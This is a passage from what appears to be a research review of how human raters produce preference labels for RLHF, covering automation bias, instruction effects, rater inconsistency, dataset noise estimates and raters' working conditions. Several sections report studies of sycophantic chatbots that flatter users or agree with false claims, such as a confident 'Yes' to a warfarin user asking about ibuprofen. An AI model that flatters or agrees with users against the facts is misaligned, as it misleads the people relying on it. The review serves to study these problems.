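Labelling projects often save money through pre-annotation, in which a model suggests each label and a person corrects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people correct these suggestions. The 2,784 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct.

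The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The first three were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The other seven, on which the researchers scored everyone, included four errors. Participants caught errors at very different rates depending on the kind:

- They caught a misspelt or invented number 82 per cent of the time.
- They caught a real number taken from the wrong year or category about 77 per cent of the time.
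- They caught an error that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure only 31 per cent of the time.

With only ten tables, it is hard to separate the effect of the kind of error from the difficulty of each table. Still, the pattern suggests that a suggested label does the most harm where raters understand least. The result for one of the correct suggestions is consistent with this. Participants had to know two methods of counting emissions from electricity to recognize that it was right, and only 21 per cent accepted it. Nearly all of them would have accepted it if they had simply been deferring to the AI.

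In one of the study's three attempts to change people's behaviour, half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, so objecting took more work than agreeing. They objected less often and left more errors uncorrected, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 for the other participants, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the uncorrected errors as a harm. The extra work clearly made people more likely to agree. This kind of pressure doesn't involve anyone's opinion, and a labelling tool that required a written reason for every disagreement would presumably create it too.

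Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half the participants could win 75 pence, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. If people had been noticing errors but accepting them anyway, the bonus should have led them to point out some of those errors. The result is therefore evidence that they had not noticed them, but weak evidence, because the bonus was small and nine people in ten could not get it. Beck and colleagues suggest that the participants may already have been trying their best.

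It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. People who treat an AI's suggestions as evidence should trust it less after three errors in a row, and these participants apparently did not. But those who missed the early errors had no reason to trust it less.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical left fewer errors uncorrected and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants who had not taken the questionnaire, and so were most like ordinary recruits, performed much like those who were keen on AI. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other trait may explain the link. Screening out AI enthusiasts might improve the corrections, or it might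 only select people who object more.

The biggest gap in the design is that every participant saw a suggestion. Without a group that read the tables unaided, one can't tell how many of the errors would have happened anyway. The researchers could count the errors that people left uncorrected because the task had right answers. If a labelling tool had pre-selected the confident warfarin response, a rater who left it selected would have produced an ordinary preference label.

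### Instructions and training

Instructions count as pressure here, even though developers want raters to follow them, because they can change labels without changing raters' understanding or values. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) set out to change labels in this way.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point for every move, gaining one for each coin and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. They then saw pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred. They could sensibly choose by adding up the points collected along each route or by judging how far each route's moves fell short of the best possible ones. These two methods can conflict, for instance when one route picks up a coin but leads away from the goal.

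The researchers tried to push people towards one way or the other:

- In the first experiment, they displayed either each route's points or its shortfall beside the routes, without telling anyone to use the number. About 40 people saw each version, and about 40 more saw no number. Labels moved towards whichever number was on display.
- In the second, they taught ten people to calculate the points and ten others to calculate the shortfall, with worked examples and practice. Compared with ten people who got no such training, both groups moved in the direction they had been taught. When the researchers repeated the experiment and switched to a new game after the training, only the people trained to count points still showed the effect. Those trained on the shortfall found it harder to stay focused and to apply what they had learned.
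- In the third, they changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved labels slightly but significantly towards counting points. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

The groups in the second and third experiments were tiny. The statistical tests compared individual labels although each person gave dozens, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. In another version of the game, a rewording produced no significant shift towards the rule the researchers were aiming for, but a significant shift towards a different rule.

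Everyone in these experiments had learned the same scoring system, and the researchers tested whether they understood the task, so neither ignorance nor a difference in values can easily explain why the groups labelled routes differently. In the third experiment, people may have just answered the question they were given, which would be reasonable. The first experiment is more troubling because nobody told participants to use the number. They may have taken it as useful information or as a hint about what the researchers wanted, and the design does not separate the two.

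Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this influence good because RLHF relies on a mathematical assumption about how people choose, and labels that fit the assumption can make training work better. They add that the difference between the two ways of choosing mostly disappears when raters judge single chatbot responses, so the specific effects may not appear in ordinary preference labels, though the sensitivity to wording and display might. That sensitivity would fit the InstructGPT team's suspicion that raters rewarded hedging because their instructions told them to value humility.

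Knowing what the labels are for may also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. People sometimes knew what they thought but answered differently to teach the system better behaviour, so their labels did not record their own judgement.

### Answers that agree with the person rating them

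A response can also make agreeing easier by taking the rater's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either supported the writer or agreed with the Reddit verdict, and rated it as if they were the writer. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

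In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effect on ratings was similar in size whether the conflict was imaginary or their own, which matters for labelling because paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. However, participants with imaginary conflicts were told to put themselves in the writer's place, and flattery might have less effect on a rater without such instructions.

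The agreeable answers appear to have influenced what these people believed, and they do not seem to have been giving high ratings to answers they privately thought were wrong. After discussing their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot, participants rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the other chatbot. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), expanded the work to three experiments with 2,405 people and again found that a single conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility.

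A later study suggests that people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two sycophantic versions agreed and flattered to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. Two hundred people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

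On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of the three measures. The baseline was already quite agreeable. It sided with users 71.7 per cent of the time in a test where a neutral model would do so about 50 per cent of the time. Similarly, the sycophantic chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues supported users about as often as ordinary commercial models do. In both studies, people gave lower ratings to a model that was less agreeable than they were probably used to.

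When a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. But the 200 participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw those questions, so their ratings do not show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, and people may have disliked the tone. An experiment that varied tone and readiness to disagree separately, on questions with known answers, would be far more useful for judging preference labels.

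People may have taken the objective version's arguments seriously even though they liked it less. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9 per cent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 per cent for the baseline, although the overall difference between versions was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. If the result holds up, people can learn from a response they rate poorly, and a satisfaction rating would not measure that learning.

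All of these participants rated a single chatbot or response. A rater who sees an agreeable response beside a critical one might notice the flattery more easily. People can recognize it when asked. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large gap. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without changing its effect on them. If the same is true of raters, telling them to watch for flattery could change how they describe a response without changing which one they choose.

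## What existing preference datasets show

Researchers can compare the labels in an existing preference dataset, although they cannot plant errors in it as they can in an experiment. They have measured how often two raters make the same choice, whether one rater gives the same answer twice, and which kinds of response raters tend to prefer.

### How often raters agree

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed about 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's figure for HH-RLHF is lower, at 63 per cent, but it measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that raters, mostly graduate students, agreed 81 per cent of the time when ties were left out. When ties counted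 as a third answer, agreement fell to 63 per cent, close to the 59 per cent among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who could also declare a tie.

None of these figures measures how often raters are right. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two raters each find it independently with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves this formula unchanged, so 73 per cent agreement fits raters who are right 84 per cent of the time and raters who are right 16 per cent of the time equally well.

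Even if InstructGPT's raters were usually right, most raters may well be wrong on questions where the bad answer sounds better. In the earlier warfarin example, only thirty of a hundred raters knew the facts. If the other seventy guess, a random pair of raters agrees 54 per cent of the time and the majority is right. If all seventy choose the wrong answer because it sounds confident, a random pair agrees 58 per cent of the time and the majority is wrong. A developer who chose between these two sets of labels by their agreement would pick the one in which the majority is wrong.

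### Estimates of label noise

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to estimate how many labels are wrong in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
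| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios, but they describe the flagged labels as only potentially noisy. Nobody confirmed that the 125,334 labels flagged in HH-RLHF were mistaken. A label can contradict the model's prediction because the rater made a mistake, the rater had unusual tastes, or the model was poor.

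The researchers' data setup may also have raised the figure for HH-RLHF. They model responses one at a time instead of in pairs, and their 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's public training set. A decent response that lost to a better one would then count as rejected, and a model could easily get that label wrong even if the rater made no mistake.

This kind of check can miss a bias that raters share. If every rater prefers confident answers, a model can learn to predict their choices very well, and the software is unlikely to flag them. HelpSteer's 3.6 per cent is good evidence that its labels are predictable, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Human labels appear at both ends of the range, so human labelling alone cannot explain why HH-RLHF looks so noisy.

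### Answers without opinions

A rater may have no preference to report, but agreement rates and noise estimates both rest on the assumption that a label is an attempt to report one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that American voters may likewise have no opinion on the questions they answer. He used interviews in which the same people answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, their answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next.

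Converse found that these people's answers drifted no further over four years than over two. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the drift should have been larger over four years. He concluded that some people held firm opinions and that many others were answering more or less at random. These random answers are the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues believe they have found in preference data.

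People give such answers partly to be cooperative and partly to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. A non-attitude can involve both of this report's main problems, because the rater has no basis for a judgement but feels obliged to give one. However, the pressure is to answer, not to agree with anyone.

Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from respondents having no real opinions. The same doubt applies to preference labels. A rater who picks a different response as more "helpful" the second time may have no opinion, or may have read the word differently.

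Other people form a preference only when someone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In his earlier work with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They did so because they focused more on the odds when choosing and more on the prize when pricing. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students may have been doing something similar, since their scores matched their direct choices only 60 per cent of the time.

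Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a constructed preference can be reasonable. If a rater would choose response A three times out of four, for example, the rater has a weak preference, and a model that allows for random variation in choices can represent it. They object to treating a non-attitude the same way, because there is no preference behind the variation. They also object to treating a choice this way if it depends on wording that the model being trained should not learn to respond to.

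### One rater, two answers

To look for preference labels given without understanding or under pressure to agree, researchers need raters who have judged the same thing more than once. Most preference datasets contain few repeated judgments, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two unusual datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100.

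The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. To measure similarity, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it was roughly the standard deviation of the differences in each person's scores.

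By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. Both percentages include people who had good reason to give different scores.

The 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had matching prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 also had responses from the same model. The scores in the 71 pairs with different responses are not contradictory, because the raters were scoring different answers to the same question.

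This may also explain why other figures in the paper are much higher than 19.9 per cent. Its appendix counts 43,933 pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent, and the main results give a median rate per rater of 56.4 per cent. PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to the same prompt side by side, and a larger pool that included those answers would show bigger differences.

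The 673 observations from PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one prompt is more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. About half the raters scored the second more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. Across the four pairs, raters followed the expected order by that margin roughly 106 times, and these cases are included in the 35.7 per cent counted as inconsistent.

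A stricter count in the same paper avoids this problem. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between prompts that ask for the same thing, and cases where someone scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. These make up 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6 per cent.

### The greeting and the reactor

One PRISM participant scored the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no real preference could produce such scores. The participant may well have had no view about greetings and moved the slider because the task required it. The other responses on the screen might also explain the scores, since a plain greeting could look poor beside a warmer one and fine beside a nonsensical one.

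The researchers classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same:

- They called 25 of them (57 per cent) non-attitudes. These included the greeting and an accurate answer about burying a geocache, which one person scored 89 and then 15.
- They called 14 (32 per cent) constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
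- They put four down to faults in the measurement, such as a rater who gave 47 to a response that merely repeated the prompt and gave the same response 1 on another occasion.
- They judged that the remaining case reflected a real but unsettled opinion about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

All 44 cases are in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57 per cent figure for non-attitudes is not an estimate for preference labels in general. Estimating how common any of these categories is would require knowing how many identical repeats received similar scores.

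The classification is also partly circular. The researchers asked whether a person could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting. They then reported that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude. They acknowledge that they were interpreting behaviour and could not observe people's thoughts.

All 25 non-attitudes concerned generic exchanges or factual questions. None concerned values, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that the problem matters most for values, although there were only four value-laden cases. The factual cases are more relevant to comprehension. A rater who scores a correct answer about geocaching 89 and later 15 may have no opinion about the topic, may have entered one score by mistake, or may not know whether the answer is correct.

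Lack of knowledge could also explain some of the PluriHarms results. Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, in different technical language. One rater scored the prompt about "boron control systems" and ignored alarms at 100, and the prompt about "boron levels" and suppressed shutdown mechanisms at 0. For this pair, 24 per cent of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 22 per cent for a similar pair about analysing software for weaknesses and only 5 per cent for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

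Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these differences as constructed preferences. But a rater who does not know what boron does in a reactor cannot easily tell that the two requests are equivalent, and has to judge them by how alarming they sound. The researchers note that raters may lack the knowledge needed to judge harm on technical subjects. The study used only three pairs and did not test what raters knew, so its data fit either explanation.

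### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters are more permissive about harm, so their inconsistency is not random noise. They base this argument on a different measure from the one they used to compare pairs.

An analysis of PluriHarms grouped the dataset's prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. It then divided this by the variation in the same person's scores for random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so most scored related prompts somewhat alike.

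People with below-average ratios rated prompts as more harmful. Splitting raters at the median ratio produced two groups whose mean scores differed by 13.19 points. If the groups are about the same size, removing one moves the overall mean by only about half that, or between six and seven points, but the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters.

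Strictness could also produce a low ratio by itself. A rater who gives nearly every prompt about privacy the maximum score would look more consistent than one who separates mild requests from serious ones, because the first rater's scores hardly vary. On the earlier test with pairs of prompts, a rater who scored every prompt 100 would look perfectly consistent. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured consistency.

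They also simulated a small labelling project by drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. The paper reports that leaving out the more inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the appendix, however, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is 11.3 per cent. The published percentage fits the sum of the two counts, which would make it an overestimate of the effect of filtering.

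Either figure is large enough to matter to a developer, but neither shows that filtering made the verdicts more accurate, because there are no known correct harmfulness scores to check them against. Removing a random half of the raters would probably change some borderline verdicts too, and comparing those changes with the ones from filtering would show how many are related to inconsistency.

Filtering out raters who vary their scores might discard a difference in values. If these raters are also more permissive, a developer who removes them to improve data quality gets a stricter panel, and probably a stricter model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting these raters improves a reward model.

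Developers could not easily avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring different people. Age, education, politics and the other traits in the data explained almost none of the variation in consistency. The theme of the prompts mattered more than the person rating them. This is evidence against the idea that a few careless raters cause most of the inconsistency, and it suggests that developers should worry at least as much about what they ask people to judge.

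### Do raters prefer agreement?

Other researchers have tested more directly for directional bias by checking whether people choose responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, relevance and writing quality, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which response the rater had chosen.

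Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though it changed the odds only modestly. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. The statistical model included both features, so the effect of matching views was not just a result of users tending to be right and raters liking true answers. However, this control for truthfulness depended on GPT-4's ability to tell which answers were true. The finding is also a correlation, so matching views may have gone along with other qualities that the 23 features missed.

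A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), challenges the idea that raters generally reward flattery. The researchers, most of them at Meta, note that agreeing with a user is often right because what the user says is true. To separate such agreement from sycophancy, they had an AI grader assess both the user's claim and how the response treated it.

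The grader first identifies the user's claims and labels each one, for example, as valid, contested, unsupported or invalid. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-step scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). If a user on warfarin writes "Ibuprofen is safe for me", the claim is invalid. "Probably best not" is a soft challenge and would score about 1, while the confident "Yes" would score 6.

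The researchers took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive gap means that people leaned towards agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
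| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

People can prefer a more agreeable response because it is also clearer or more accurate, so a gap of 10.6 per cent does not mean that flattery determined 10.6 per cent of the labels. Ties also make the gaps smaller. With ties excluded, people preferred the more agreeable response about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

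Some of this preference was for responses that did not challenge claims unnecessarily. In all three datasets, the losing response was more likely than the winner to make an unnecessary challenge. The gaps for inappropriate agreement were smaller than the overall gaps: 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

### Where the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is often appropriate, but their breakdown by type of claim only partly supports this.

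| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF fits their conclusion fairly well, since the gap is much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid ones. In Chatbot Arena, though, the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, and agreement with those should worry a developer most. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims.

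An invalid moral claim is harder to identify than a false statement about a drug. In one of the paper's examples, a landlord has ignored mould that made a child ill, and the tenant plans to ruin his ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. The tenant's anger is justified but doesn't excuse the fake reviews, and people could disagree about how firmly a chatbot should object. Some of the Chatbot Arena gap may come from voters whose moral judgements differ from the grader's.

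Voters on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) also judge responses to their own messages. They may believe a claim they have just made, in which case a response that agrees with it will look correct to them. The preference for agreeable responses was stronger when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, they slightly preferred the response that agreed less (a gap of −3.5 per cent).

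The small gap in Community Alignment may be partly due to the responses as well as the raters. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, had one model write four responses at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. These responses may differ more in outlook than in whether they agree with the user, which would explain why nearly 70 per cent of the pairs tied on agreeability. The raters also came from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in five countries, and no analysis so far separates the effect of how the raters were recruited from that of how the responses were written.

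Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative panels might help developers capture preferences against flattery. They may be right, but three of them also worked on Community Alignment, and that dataset's results vary by type of claim in ways the overall gap does not show. Among its American raters, the gap was +10.1 per cent for invalid factual claims and −14.2 per cent for users' contested claims about themselves. The figure for factual claims comes from about 125 choices, too few to show much about American raters, but it is a reason not to treat +1.5 per cent as proof that this panel resisted flattery on every subject.

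### How far to trust the grader

All these gaps depend on an AI model's grading of tens of thousands of responses. The researchers tested the grader on 299 prompt-response pairs that three of them had labelled for inappropriate agreement. It matched the majority label on 275 (92 per cent). In the other 24, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. On a separate set of 99 examples, it matched 92 of the labels that experts had settled by discussion.

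These tests support the yes-or-no judgement about inappropriate agreement but do not cover the seven-step scale, which produced the gaps in both tables. When the researchers had two other AI models grade the same responses, any two graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that the two were tied, only 54 to 61 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.29 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect.

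The overall gaps were positive with all three graders, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 per cent in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 per cent in Community Alignment. If the graders' mistakes were random, they would mostly shrink the gaps, so the real preference for agreement could be stronger than measured. The figures for particular kinds of claim are less reliable because they also depend on the grader's judgement of who was right.

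The studies by Sharma and Bhattacharjee both find that the people who labelled HH-RLHF leaned modestly towards agreement, so their findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Even a modest lean in the labels could matter if training strengthens it.

### What the record leaves out

The public version of HH-RLHF stores a chosen and a rejected version of each conversation but does not identify the rater, so nobody can check whether the same person made the same choice elsewhere. Community Alignment provides much more information, with judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 sets of responses and written explanations for 44 per cent of its labels. But ten people can be misled by the same confident answer, and Wu's participants wrote plausible explanations for choices they had not made.

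As with the warfarin label, the stored text does not show whether a rater understood the response or felt pressed to agree. Someone would have had to find that out when the rater made the choice.

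## Case reports from rating work and from products

Leaked instructions, interviews with workers and company statements describe some of the conditions raters work under. These sources can show that a project told people to rate things they did not understand, or gave them too little time, but not how many labels were wrong as a result, because outsiders do not see the labels.

### The rule against skipping

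GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, supplies Google with raters who judge the responses of its Gemini chatbot. Until December 2024, the guidelines told them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. OpenAI had given InstructGPT's raters much the same advice.

Google then reversed the rule. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays internal documents seen by the news site TechCrunch, quotes the new wording as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Raters could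 now skip a task only if the prompt or response was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to "someone better".

A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood, such as formatting. That could work if the form has a separate score for accuracy. If raters choose only which response is better overall, they will base the whole comparison on the parts they understand. The note would then be the only sign that a rater had not understood the rest. Google did not explain in its statement what it does with the notes.

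Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working. This could mean that Google uses the ratings only for testing, or that thousands of ratings together change its systems although no single rating does. The second reading is closer to the truth for Google's search business. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes about 16,000 contract raters whose scores help test and train search rankings, although no single score changes a page's ranking. Google may treat Gemini ratings differently.

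Even ratings used only for testing can affect a model, because developers use test results to decide which version to release. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which checks whether a response is accurate against material supplied with the question. It therefore doesn't test answers to questions that come without such material, like the woman's question about ibuprofen.

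Google does not appear to have announced any change to the rule since. In April 2025, GlobalLogic workers published a letter demanding better pay parity and job security, according to The Nation (2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine. That August, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their jobs. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, relaying a report in Wired, describes them as "super raters", many with master's degrees or doctorates, who made AI responses more natural and accurate. Google answered that they were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. The report does not cover who took over their work. If nobody did, the project had fewer people suited to judging answers to a cardiology question.

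### Time limits

Raters complained about time before the skipping rule was introduced. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed people who rated answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, for the contractors Appen and Accenture. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour. A passage from the same investigation, reproduced by OSNews, describes deadlines as short as three minutes. It also describes raters without specific expertise assessing answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, so these raters could easily have been given the warfarin question.

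The fullest recent account is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 15 of whom also gave interviews of about an hour. Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI were among the most common employers. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those, over a third of the whole sample, felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

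In the interviews, one worker on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that supplies raters to AI companies, recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a response as long as an essay. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and the worker earned nothing for it. A Telus worker who checked videos for rule-breaking content, rather than comparing chatbot responses, described being paid for five minutes however long the job took. Paying for the estimated time discourages careful checking, as paying by the task does.

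More than 60 per cent of respondents had skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because they had too little time, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. The 2024 rule stopped Gemini's raters from skipping prompts because they lacked the relevant knowledge, although prompts outside a rater's field are also likely to take the longest.

AWU-CWA, a union that represents some of these workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, recruited the survey's respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Many respondents did work other than rating chatbots, such as moderating content. The summary gives a figure of 87 per cent for those who regularly get tasks for which they are not adequately trained, but the detailed figures add up to 83 per cent, and that includes people who get such tasks only once a month. The share who get them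 several times a week or more is 46 per cent, which is still high. Neither the survey nor the interviews compared hurried ratings with unhurried ones, so they document the time limits without measuring their effect. Experiments have found that people with enough time judge information better, so the limits probably have some effect.

Conditions also vary between projects on the same platform. Nieman Lab spoke to Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who uses a rubric to rate chatbot conversations for Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks. She called the work, which pays about $17 to $20 an hour, an "incredibly helpful" source of income.

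### Rejected work and unclear standards

In these accounts, pressure to agree comes from reviewers and scoring systems that can cost a rater money and whose standards the rater has to guess. Raters are rarely told outright which response to choose. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, only 14 per cent of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension.

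Workers described having tasks rejected without explanation. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had an answer marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. The worker could appeal, but managers recommended doing more tasks to raise the average instead of relying on appeals. The worker also complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective. The worker seems to have understood the material better than the reviewer, so better training would not have helped. The easiest way to avoid another dispute would be to learn what that reviewer liked.

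A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97 per cent accuracy while working from documents that did not cover the range of responses they saw. Accuracy has to be measured against someone's answers. Raters can try to match those answers on factual questions by trying to be right, but on matters of judgement, a rater who wants to keep the job has reason to predict the official answer instead of giving their own preference. High agreement on those judgements would then show that raters had learned to predict the official answers.

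It is unknown how often raters try to please a reviewer by choosing a response they think is worse. None of the workers quoted in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report described doing this. People might not admit to it, but it is also possible that most of these workers resented the scoring and rated honestly anyway.

### Hiring experts

AI companies now recruit many credentialled raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that supply programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to AI developers. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. Candidates begin with a video interview with an AI avatar, which Bianet says assesses the pace and clarity of their speech and the technical depth of their answers.

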